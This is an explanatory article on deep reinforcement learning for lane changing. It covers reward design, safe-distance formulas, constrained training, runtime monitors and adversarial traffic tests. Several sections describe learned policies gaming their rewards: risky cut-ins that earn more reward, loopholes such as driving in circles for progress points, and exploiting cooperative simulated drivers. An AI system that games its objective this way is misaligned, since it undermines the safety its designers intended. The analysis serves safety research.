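# Deep reinforcement learning for lane changing: why learned policies become unsafe and how runtime monitors limit the risk

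## How a learned lane-change controller works

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have applied it to lane changing on motorways since the late 2010s. The network drives a simulated car through thousands of short trips, receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, and learns a rule, called the policy, for when to move into a gap and when to wait. A trained policy can drive well on average and still choose a manoeuvre that causes a crash, and nobody can yet prove in advance that a realistic policy will not. Engineers therefore add components that check the policy's choices while the car is driving and block or replace the dangerous ones.

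### One decision

The policy drives one car, the controlled car ("ego vehicle" in the literature). At a fixed interval, often once a second, the policy receives a list of numbers describing the surrounding traffic. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use a list of 16 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. Twelve are the gaps and relative speeds of the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind in the controlled car's own lane and in the lanes to its left and right, out to 150 m. The other four are the controlled car's speed, its acceleration, and its lengthways and sideways distances from its goal.

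Other papers represent the surrounding traffic differently. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) also tracks six neighbours but adds their sideways distances and speeds, which brings the list to 27 numbers. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (2024) tracks four neighbours and uses ten numbers. *DRNet* (2023) replaces the list with grids of occupied and empty road cells, taken at several moments to show how the traffic is moving.

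The policy's input needs an entry even for a place with no car in it. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, fill each vacant place with an imaginary car at the edge of the perception range. This car moves at the speed limit if it is ahead and stands still if it is behind, so it never looks like a threat. None of these inputs includes a turn signal or any other direct sign of what a neighbouring driver is about to do, so the policy can infer intentions only from positions and motion.

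The controller outputs one command from a short list. The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, lists five: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, continue as before, go faster, and go slower. Nageshrao and colleagues combine four speed commands with three lane commands to get twelve. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a command to abort a lane change, because another driver may merge into the same spot at the same time.

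The policy usually chooses a manoeuvre, such as "change left" or "faster", and a separate low-level controller, built with ordinary control engineering, converts that choice into steering or throttle. In the simple version described in the Farama Foundation's *Control*, the controller sets acceleration in proportion to the difference between the target speed and the current one. To steer, it calculates the sideways speed needed to remove the car's offset from the centre of the target lane, converts that speed into a heading, and converts the heading into a front-wheel angle. Nageshrao and colleagues defend this split by arguing that a network that had to learn both deciding and steering might need much more training data. *DRNet* cites reports that modular driving systems outperform those that map sensor input directly to steering.

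Designs differ in how long a lane change takes and whether the policy can abort it. In the Ford design, a lane change takes five seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 150 m. The policy makes a decision every second and can abort the lane change at any of these decisions. Krasowski and colleagues assume a lane change takes two seconds and do not let the policy abort it once it has begun.

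### How training produces the policy

After each action the simulator returns a reward, a single number. In highway-env the reward favours high speed and driving on the right, and a collision costs points; how designers set such values, and what goes wrong when they do, is a subject of its own. Training aims at the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk. This sum is the discounted return:

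$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Nageshrao and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.9$ with one step per second, so a crash ten seconds ahead counts about 35% as much as a crash now.

A Q-value is the network's estimate of that return after a given action in a given situation. If the Q-values were exact, the controller could drive well (as the reward defines it) just by picking the action with the highest one. The deep Q-network (DQN) made this practical with neural networks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) first applied it to seven video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network has one output per action, so a single pass computes the Q-values of all the actions.

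The network learns by comparing its estimate with a slightly better-informed one, made a step later. Suppose the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$, and finds itself in situation $s'$. The Q-learning target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the reward that actually came in, plus the discounted Q-value of the best action available next. Say the network had put "change left" at 6.0, the car then earned 0.8, and the best next action has a Q-value of 5.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3, and training shifts the network's weights so that its estimate moves from 6.0 towards 5.3. If the action ended in a crash there is no next situation, and the target is just the crash penalty. Most of the target is therefore itself an estimate by the network. Only the reward term comes from the road.

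Mnih and colleagues store past steps in a memory and train on random draws from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to train on well in sequence. The learner must also sometimes act at random to find out what other actions lead to. The resulting crashes only waste time in a simulator. Nageshrao and colleagues began with entirely random actions and lowered the random share to 20% over the first 7,000 of 10,000 training episodes.

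Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy more directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of actions that turned out worse. A single batch of experience can change the policy too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method at OpenAI, limits this by clipping. Once an update has moved an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction the batch favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

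Krasowski and colleagues compared PPO, DQN and a blend of the two for lane changing, using recorded motorway traffic. The PPO policy reached its goal in 93.5% of test cases and took 5.76 hours to train, against 89.7% and 11.71 hours for DQN. These results come from one benchmark, which ranks the methods by goals reached and gives no crash figures. PPO and DQN both maximise average reward over many trips, and neither formula includes a limit that the car may not cross.

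### Why engineers use learning here

The alternative is a planner made of written rules. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* describes a widely used pair. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes an acceleration from the car's speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. MOBIL (for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change") governs lane changes with two tests. The first rules out a change if the car that would end up behind would have to brake harder than a fixed limit. The second adds the acceleration the changing car would gain to the acceleration the followers in the old and new lanes would gain or lose, with the followers' part scaled by a "politeness" factor. The car changes lanes only if the total exceeds a threshold.

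Such rules are short and easy to inspect, but they assume that other drivers behave in a fixed way. MOBIL predicts the new follower's braking with the same car-following formula, whether or not the real driver behaves that way. This hardly matters in light traffic, but in dense traffic there may be no gap that passes the test until another driver opens one, and whether the driver behind yields can depend on how the merging car approaches. *Driving Decision and Control for Autonomous Lane Change* (2019) separates the strategic decision to change lanes, for example to travel faster, from the tactical task of carrying it out. The tactical task is hard to write as rules because the car has to keep adjusting to traffic that is adjusting to it. A policy can be trained on this interaction many thousands of times, provided the simulated drivers react plausibly.

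Nageshrao and colleagues tested the claim by measuring average speed at rising traffic densities. Their policy was faster than both plain IDM and IDM with rule-based lane changes, but its advantage shrank as traffic grew denser. In the densest traffic, the learned policy and the rule-based controller both drove like plain IDM, which never changes lanes, because changing lanes was neither safe nor useful. The experiment therefore supports learning for moderately busy roads but provides little evidence about crowded merges, where the argument for learning is strongest in theory.

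### The safe distance

To say whether a lane change was dangerous one needs a standard that does not depend on whether a crash happened to follow. The usual one is the safe distance: the gap at which a following car can still avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Krasowski and colleagues compute it as

$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + v_f \, t$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, $a$ is the maximum braking deceleration and $t$ the follower's reaction time. The derivation is brief. A car braking at $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. The follower first rolls on for $v_f t$ before it brakes at all, and the leader's own stopping distance counts in the follower's favour.

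Take a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues set $a$ to 11.5 m/s², a figure they base on midsize cars such as the BMW 320i, and $t$ to 0.32 s. More cautious constants give a very different answer:

| Assumed braking and reaction time | Braking term | Reaction term | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m/s², 0.32 s | 12.0 m | 9.6 m | 21.6 m |
| 8 m/s², 1 s | 17.2 m | 30.0 m | 47.2 m |

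The same lane change can therefore be safe under one set of constants and a serious violation under the other. The braking term is zero when speeds are equal, so under the first set two cars at 30 m/s can drive 9.6 m apart. By default, the IDM drivers in highway-env aim for a gap of 55 m in the same situation.

The formula also assumes that both cars brake equally well. Yan and colleagues give each car its own braking limit (6 m/s² for the controlled car), so each stopping distance has its own denominator. If the leader in the example can brake at 11.5 m/s² and the follower only at 8 m/s², the required gap rises from 21.6 m to 38.7 m even with the short reaction time. A count of "safe-distance violations" is therefore hard to interpret without the braking limits and reaction time used to calculate it.

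The formula applies twice in a lane change, because the controlled car follows the car ahead in the new lane and leads the car behind, whose driver may not cooperate. Cutting in at 25 m/s ahead of a car doing 30 m/s requires the gap of 21.6 m or 47.2 m given in the table, measured to that rear car.

A runtime monitor evaluates such a condition while the car is driving and can raise an alarm or block an action. Some monitors check distances, some compute every place that nearby cars could reach in the next seconds (set-based prediction), and some detect signs that the policy is uncertain. When a monitor blocks the policy's action, a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over. Krasowski and colleagues use a cruise control that stays in its lane and keeps a provably safe gap. The general pattern of an unverified controller, a verified one and a switch between them is called the Simplex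 architecture.

### Test beds and measures

Nearly all the results on learned lane changing come from simulation, and four test beds recur.

Highway-env is the lightest simulator. By default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the policy drives for 40 seconds on a four-lane road with 50 vehicles and makes one decision per second. The other cars follow the IDM and MOBIL rules, so a policy trained there has only encountered drivers that follow those rules. SUMO is an open-source simulator that covers whole road networks and has its own rule-based lane-change model. Nageshrao and colleagues drew on that model for their rule-based baseline.

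CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator with more detailed vehicle physics, but Yan and colleagues' setup is unrealistic in other ways. They take the exact position of every car from the simulator, which leaves out the errors that cameras or radar would introduce. Their highway traffic also starts at only 5 to 6 m/s, and the controlled car may not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h).

The fourth test bed is a set of drone recordings of German motorways. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) filmed traffic at six sites and extracted the paths of 110,000 vehicles over 16.5 hours, including 5,600 complete lane changes. Drivers do not notice the drone, so they behave naturally. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), the recordings contain mostly higher-speed driving and are less suited to studying slow, jammed traffic.

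Krasowski and colleagues turn highD recordings into tests by replacing one recorded vehicle with the controlled car and setting that vehicle's final position as the goal. Each test lasts about twelve seconds. The surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the controlled car does, so they don't brake or make room for it and may hit it from behind. The team reasonably excludes collisions that the controlled car did not cause, but this requires deciding who was at fault before counting collisions. Simulated traffic can react to the controlled car, but its behavior comes from formulas instead of recorded human driving.

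The most common safety measure is the collision rate, the share of test drives that end in a crash. Yan and colleagues report its complement, the collision-free rate, separately for training and for use afterwards. Safe-distance violations include near misses that the collision rate leaves out; Krasowski and colleagues measure them in seconds spent too close. Both measures need to be paired with a measure of usefulness, such as goals reached or average speed, because a car can avoid lane-change crashes by never changing lanes. In the highD tests, human drivers changed lanes in only about one scenario in ten, so a policy can score well there with very few lane changes.

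## How reward training leaves unsafe lane changes in the policy

Reward training can work as intended and still produce a policy that makes dangerous lane changes, because some risky manoeuvres increase the total reward. Part of the cause is the size of the penalty for a crash. Crashes also become rare as the policy improves, so it has few examples to learn from. An explicit safety limit gives only partial protection because it usually applies to an average over many drives.

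### The price of a crash

Krasowski and colleagues give the controlled car 100 points for reaching its goal and take away 100 for a collision. Consider these two terms alone. The car has to move into the next lane, and it can wait for a larger gap or cut in now. Suppose waiting gets it to the goal in 90% of drives and makes it miss the goal, without harm, in the rest. Cutting in always gets it there unless it crashes, which happens with probability $p$. The average rewards are

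$$\text{wait: } 0.9 \times 100 = 90 \qquad\qquad \text{cut in: } 100(1-p) - 100p = 100 - 200p$$

Cutting in has the higher expected reward whenever the crash probability $p$ is below 5%. A cut-in that ends in a crash one time in 25 earns 92 points on average, so a perfectly trained policy would choose it.

A larger crash penalty $C$ moves the break-even risk to $10/(100+C)$, which shrinks but never reaches zero:

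| Crash penalty | Cutting in pays if the crash risk is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The 10 in the formula is the gain from a successful cut-in compared with waiting. If waiting succeeds only half the time, as it might in dense traffic, the gain is 50 and the break-even risk at the original penalty is 25%. The break-even risk is therefore highest where gaps are hardest to find.

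The full reward has three more terms. The car earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and five for each step in the goal's lane. When its gap $d$ is shorter than the safe distance, it loses $10\,(d_{\text{safe}}/d - 1)$ points, so it loses 10 points at half the safe distance. These terms have opposing effects on how much risk the reward tolerates. A twelve-second drive at 30 m/s covers 360 m and earns 360 points for progress, so the crash penalty cancels the reward for only 100 m of driving (the car also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, since a collision ends the episode). But ten steps at half the safe distance take away as many points as the crash penalty. The risk that the full reward tolerates therefore differs from 5% and can't be calculated from the two 100-point values alone.

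### Testing a reward before training

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed a way to calculate that tolerance for any reward function. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for the missing particulars. Their method compares the total reward $G$ of three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Any sensible ranking puts the crash last and the successful trip first. The indifference point is the success probability $p$ at which setting out earns the same on average as staying parked:

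$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

In their worked example, a successful trip earns 10, a parked car −5 and a crash −10. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.25, so driving is better once more than one trip in four succeeds. At $p = 0.25$ there are three crashes for every successful trip, and each crashing trip covers half the route. On a 1 km route, driving therefore earns as much as parking even with one crash every 0.83 km.

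Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation. In seven, the trip that crashed halfway earned more than the parked car, so driving would have been the better choice at any crash rate. In the other two, the parked car earned more than the crashed trip, but driving could still be the better choice at very high crash rates. Under the stricter of the two, written for driving among pedestrians, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still earn more than the parked car. That comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary teenage rate by 37. They also left out discounting, which nearly all of the ten used in training, and one of the seven came from a racing game, which they do not hold to road standards. These caveats don't change the finding much, because the gap is three orders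 of magnitude.

Min, Kim and Huh used one of the seven rewards to train a motorway policy, published in 2019. According to Knox and colleagues, this reward gives up to 1 point per step for speed and 0.5 for each vehicle overtaken, and deducts 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. Ten steps at top speed, or twenty vehicles overtaken, therefore offset the penalty for one collision.

The team proposes eight sanity checks, including the comparison of parked and crashing trips and the indifference point. A third check is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of rewarding the outcome. Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping. One penalised every lane change, which also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. A fourth check is for loopholes that a trained policy exploits, such as driving in circles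 to collect progress points. The remaining four are warning signs: omitted outcomes, outcomes counted twice, incomplete published descriptions, and tuning by trial and error.

All eight teams that described their process tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Reward values chosen this way suit the algorithm, training time and traffic used in the tuning runs, and their effect elsewhere is unknown. A designer who sees few crashes in those runs also has no reason to ask what crash rate would be acceptable under the reward.

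One practical argument for low crash penalties is that a beginner policy crashes so often that, under a realistic penalty, its best option is to stand still. In lane changing, the equivalent is never leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can begin with a small crash penalty and raise it gradually to its true value. Both proposals seem sound for getting past the beginner stage, but neither helps much with the statistical problem of learning from a very large penalty on a very rare event.

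### Rare crashes and large penalties

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how rare accidents affect the average return of a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly. A trip with an accident returns $-r$ and occurs with probability $p$, so accidents contribute $-pr$ to the average return. If $pr$ is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score better than a careful one. To rule this out, $r$ has to be well above $1/p$.

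Take the smallest penalty on that scale, $r = 1/p$, and let $X$ be the part of the return that comes from crashes. $X$ is $-1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so

$$E[X] = -1, \qquad E[X^2] = p \cdot \frac{1}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[X] = \frac{1}{p} - 1 \approx \frac{1}{p}$$

For a crash probability of one in a million, the variance of the return is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, while the rest of the return stays between −1 and 1. Averaging over $n$ episodes reduces the standard error to $1000/\sqrt{n}$, so reaching 0.1 takes $n = 10^8$ episodes. At twelve seconds each, these episodes amount to 38 years of simulated driving and would contain only about a hundred crashes. All this would estimate the average return of just one fixed policy, and training changes the policy thousands of times.

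Raising the penalty makes the estimate worse, since a penalty ten times larger multiplies the variance by a hundred. Methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO's simpler predecessors, weight each trip's contribution by its return, so a single crash would count as much as a million ordinary trips. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical return, from each trip's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline then becomes equally hard to estimate. They add that any algorithm that learns only from sampled trips needs an average of $1/p$ trips to see one accident, where $p$ is the probability of an accident on each trip. The policy that Nageshrao and colleagues trained for 10,000 episodes would have had a 1% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million crash at least once.

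The argument that crashes are too rare to learn from applies only to good policies. A policy early in training crashes constantly and has plenty of examples to learn from, and many published policies are still near that stage. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports a mean collision rate of about 8.6%, or roughly one crash in twelve drives, for a plain DQN policy on highway-env's motorway task, averaged over ordinary and altered traffic. Scarcity cannot explain a rate that high; the size of the crash penalty, too little training or unfamiliar traffic are more likely causes. Scarcity becomes the obstacle later, as the collision rate falls toward what a public road would require.

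Learning from near misses partly makes up for the rarity of crashes, because near misses are far more frequent. A penalty for short gaps, like the one in Krasowski and colleagues' reward, gives the learner a signal on many drives that end without a crash, so the limit of $1/p$ trips does not apply. But this penalty is reward shaping, with the risks that Knox and colleagues describe, and it works only for crashes that are preceded by short gaps. If a neighbouring car swerves across from a comfortable distance, there are no earlier near misses to learn from.

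Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety has to come from outside the learned part. In their design, the network outputs only a target speed, a target position across the road, and a label for each nearby car that means give way, go first or keep clear. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best fits these targets and labels, under fixed rules that forbid leaving the road or coming close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. They tried this on a double merge, where cars from both sides have to cross over within 100 m, and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software. The rules protect only against what the prediction includes, and the planned path covers only one second, much less time than a car needs to stop from motorway speed.

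### Limits on the average cost

Constrained training keeps safety inside the learning process but takes it out of the reward. The framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a reward $r$ and, separately, a cost $c$, which might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, write the task as

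$$\max_{\pi}\; E[R_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[K_0] \le C$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R_0$ is the discounted return of a whole drive, $K_0$ is the same discounted sum taken over the costs, and $C$ is now a cost budget. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a crash is worth and states an acceptable crash rate instead.

The constraint's weakness is that $E$ is an average over all drives. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows one crash per hundred drives. Suppose that in one drive in a thousand, a slow lorry blocks the controlled car just as a fast car comes up from behind in the next lane, and the policy pulls out into the fast car's path every time. The expected cost is 0.001, a tenth of the budget, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though it crashes whenever this situation arises. Tomashevskiy makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions and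 proposes a runtime monitor that converts the unused budget into a limit on each action. In her doctoral dissertation, Krasowski (2024) writes that methods based on rewards or constraints achieve safety "in expectation only".

Discounting loosens the limit further. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash ten seconds into the drive counts about a third as much as one at the start, so a budget of 0.01 permits nearly three such crashes per hundred drives.

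A budget of zero would in principle close the gap, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if essentially every drive incurs none. But Hu and colleagues report that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations in practice. As violations become rare, the cost signal becomes sparse, and learning stalls for the same reason as with a large crash penalty.

The most common way to solve the constrained problem also brings the price back. The Lagrangian method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

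$$L(\pi,\lambda) = E[R_0] + \lambda\,(C - E[K_0])$$

During training, $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds its cost budget and falls while the policy stays below it. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* uses a PID controller, a standard feedback rule, to adjust $\lambda$ according to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. In both versions, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training sets this penalty automatically, which is better than guessing it, but the policy still trades crashes against reward at that rate.

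### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive objectives replace the plain average with a measure that focuses on bad outcomes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In the cut-in example, the worst 1% of waiting drives all miss the goal and receive a reward of 0. If a cut-in crashes with probability $p$ below 1%, crashes make up a share $p/0.01$ of its worst 1%, and the average there is $100 - 200p/0.01$. Cutting in therefore scores higher than waiting only if $p$ is below 0.5%, whereas the plain average favored it for any $p$ below 5%.

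That is ten times stricter but still a break-even point. The objective is also harder to estimate because only one drive in a hundred provides data for it.

Hu and colleagues base the risk measure on predictions. Several networks predict the next situation and its cost, and the policy's risk is a weighted sum of the predicted cost and the uncertainty of the prediction, which grows when the networks disagree. A situation can therefore count as risky even if no crash has ever occurred in it. This addresses the shortage of examples more directly than a larger penalty would. However, the training constraint again limits only the expected value of this risk, so a policy can satisfy it and still take a dangerous action in an uncommon situation. Krasowski and colleagues accept that policies trained with a risk measure drive more cautiously, but object that nobody can prove these policies are free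 of unsafe behaviour.

### Taking unsafe actions out of the learning target

Constrained Q-learning, which Kalweit and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds the constraint into the Q-learning target. Where the ordinary target uses the best next action of all, the constrained version uses the best among those that pass a safety test:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s', a')$$

In the earlier Q-learning example, the target was 5.3. If the best next action is an unsafe cut-in and the best safe one has a Q-value of only 3.0, the constrained target is 3.5. The network's estimates then no longer include the reward from unsafe moves that a position makes possible. Yan and colleagues report that this method outperformed reward shaping and Lagrangian training in the settings that Kalweit and colleagues tested. Excluding an action involves no averaging, so the method avoids the problem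 in the lorry example above. However, it relies on the safety test being correct in each situation.

Yan and colleagues combine such a test with a redesigned reward in a system called MoE-RM-SRL, published in June 2026. "RM" stands for reward machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them, in which the current state determines the reward. Theirs has four states: keeping the lane at a safe distance from the car ahead, keeping the lane too close to it, changing lanes with safe distances to all four neighbouring cars, and changing lanes with at least one distance too short. The reward is the car's speed divided by a desired speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe ones. The desired speed is normally the speed limit, but drops to the speed of the car ahead when that car is near and any of the distances is too short.

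This reward is tidier than a list of hand-tuned penalties, but it can still favour an unsafe lane change. With the paper's speed limit of 10 m/s, a controlled car following another at 5 m/s with a safe gap earns 0.5 per step. If it spends 16 steps (two seconds) in the unsafe state while changing lanes, it gives up 8 points. In a free lane it then earns 1 per step instead of 0.5, so it recovers the loss after another two seconds, ignoring a small effect of discounting.

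The mixture of experts (MoE) is meant to stop unsafe actions from reaching the car. It consists of up to 11 deep Q-networks. One can choose among all four actions (speed up, slow down, keep speed or change lane), four each lack one action, and six each lack two. Before every action, the system checks the safe distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in both lanes and looks up the permissible actions in a table. For instance, a lane change is not permissible if the gap to a car in the next lane is too short. If the table rules out the first network's choice, the system uses a network that lacks that action. If that network's choice is also ruled out, the system uses one that lacks both rejected actions. If the third choice is ruled out too, it takes the remaining action.

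The table always allows at least one action, even when none is good. If the car is too close to the vehicles both ahead and behind and the next lane is not clear, the table marks keeping the current speed as safe. That may be the least bad choice, but no calculation shows that it avoids a collision.

Yan and colleagues compared the system with several others, including a plain DQN, a DQN trained with the Lagrangian method, and a simpler check that goes through the actions in order of Q-value and takes the first safe one. They ran each comparison in ordinary traffic and again with neighbouring cars that sometimes force their way into the controlled car's lane. The share of drives without a collision was:

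| Test | Plain DQN | Lagrangian DQN | First safe action by Q-value | MoE-RM-SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

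The Lagrangian method did well on the two-lane road and poorly elsewhere, which fits the theoretical objection. This is weak evidence against constrained training in general, because a rival team set up this baseline. The plain DQN also looks badly trained. It crashed in over 90% of two-lane drives, while Tomashevskiy's crashed in under 10%, though in a different simulator.

In ordinary traffic, the simple check did almost as well as the larger system of 11 networks. The larger system did better when other cars forced their way in, but it still crashed in 5% to 7% of those drives. On a road with more than two lanes, it had no collisions in ordinary traffic and a collision rate of 13.4% with forced lane changes. This is probably because the safe-distance rules assume that a neighbouring car brakes hard in its own lane, while a sudden move sideways can remove the gap altogether. It is harder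 to explain why the system had no collisions while training against the same forced lane changes on two lanes, yet crashed in 7.1% of drives afterwards.

Yan and colleagues also removed one component at a time in the two-lane test with forced lane changes. With the complete system, 92.9% of drives were free of collisions. This fell to 87.1% without the reward machine, 38.8% without the 11 networks and their safety table, and 37.7% without the mapping functions, which among other things define how the checks treat a car that straddles the lane line. Most of the protection thus came from checking actions before the car carried them out, and comparatively little from the better reward.

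All these checks relied on the exact vehicle states that CARLA supplies. On a real car, a measurement error of a few metres could cause the checks to permit a lane change they would otherwise reject.

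## Traffic the policy did not meet in training

A good reward does not protect a policy from traffic that its simulator never produced. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. In lane changing, much of it comes from other drivers. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) attributes the shift to neighbouring cars whose behaviour changes during the interaction, and adds that training explores rare dangerous events too little.

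### Q-values for unfamiliar situations

Once training ends, a Q-network is a fixed formula. It turns any list of gaps and speeds into a Q-value for each action, whether or not anything similar occurred in training, and nothing in the output marks a value as a guess. (Detecting unfamiliar situations is a job for a separate monitor.)

Training tends to correct overestimated Q-values, because the policy tries the overrated action and earns less reward than predicted. This correction does not happen for situations missing from training, so the errors there can be large. The controller still picks the action with the highest Q-value, which may be an overestimate.

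Suppose the true value of waiting is 2 points higher than that of cutting in, and each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, cutting in gets the higher Q-value in about 0.2% of cases. If the standard deviation is 2, as might happen in unfamiliar traffic, this rises to 24%. Overestimation also grows with the number of actions. With the larger standard deviation, the highest Q-value is on average 2.3 points too high when there are five equally good actions, and 3.3 points too high when there are twelve.

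### Simulated drivers who make room

The rule-based drivers in most simulators follow the IDM, which sets a car's acceleration to

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap ahead, $s^*$ the desired gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets the desired speed to 10 m/s, the minimum gap $s_0$ to 2 m, the time gap $T$ to 1.5 s, the acceleration constant $a$ to 1 m/s² and the comfortable braking constant $b$ to 1.67 m/s².

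If the controlled car cuts in at 8 m/s, 10 m ahead of an IDM car doing 10 m/s, the IDM car's desired gap becomes 24.7 m and it brakes at 6.1 m/s² with no reaction time. Braking at 0.2 m/s² would have been enough to avoid contact. A policy trained among such drivers learns that the car behind always opens a gap. A human driver might brake gently, fail to notice, or speed up to keep the controlled car out.

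Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, describe IDM traffic as predictable and cooperative, and warn that a policy can learn to exploit the formula instead of how to drive among people. Replayed cars, by contrast, never react to the controlled car. They may also leave a gap at the right moment because, in the recording, they were making room for the human driver the controlled car has replaced.

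### Traffic trained to obstruct a lane change

Chen and colleagues tested how a learned controller performs when other drivers do not make room. In their four-car CARLA scene, the controlled car must move one lane to the left within 300 m and 30 seconds. One car is ahead of it in its own lane, and the target lane has one car ahead and one behind. Starting gaps come partly from recordings of drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and starting speeds average 10 m/s.

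The learned controller is a deep Q-network (DQN) that decides whether to start the lane change, while conventional software plans the path and steers. It trained for 500 episodes among cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The comparison controller uses gap acceptance, a rule that permits a lane change only when the spaces around the car are large enough. In ordinary traffic, both controllers completed over 99% of lane changes, with the learned one completing 99.2%.

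The team then trained a second network to drive the other three cars against the controlled car. These cars stay in their lanes and can only accelerate or brake. Their reward is

$$r_{\text{hostile}} = -r_{\text{car}} + \beta\, r_{\text{rule}}$$

where $r_{\text{car}}$ is the controlled car's own score (100 for a completed lane change, −50 for a collision, and otherwise a small amount that grows with speed). The second term, $r_{\text{rule}}$, is −50 when a hostile car breaks a traffic law, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Leaving out the speed term, the hostile cars earn:

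| Outcome | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled car completes the lane change | −100 | −100 |
| Crash, no law broken by the hostile cars | 50 | 50 |
| Crash, law broken by a hostile car | 0 | 45 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ breaking the law carries almost no penalty, and the car behind learned to speed up and ram the controlled car. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 1$ for their main results. They trained 100 hostile networks against each controller because different strategies expose different weaknesses. Each network started from different random weights and trained until it settled on a strategy.

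Against this traffic the learned controller crashed in 90.6% of runs. It sometimes hit a car ahead and sometimes stopped although there was room to change lanes. Chen and colleagues attribute this erratic behaviour to the hostile cars creating combinations of gaps and speeds that were rare in ordinary traffic. The gap-acceptance rule failed about as often, completing only 7.1% of its lane changes, but in most runs it got stuck behind cars that blocked its way rather than crashing.

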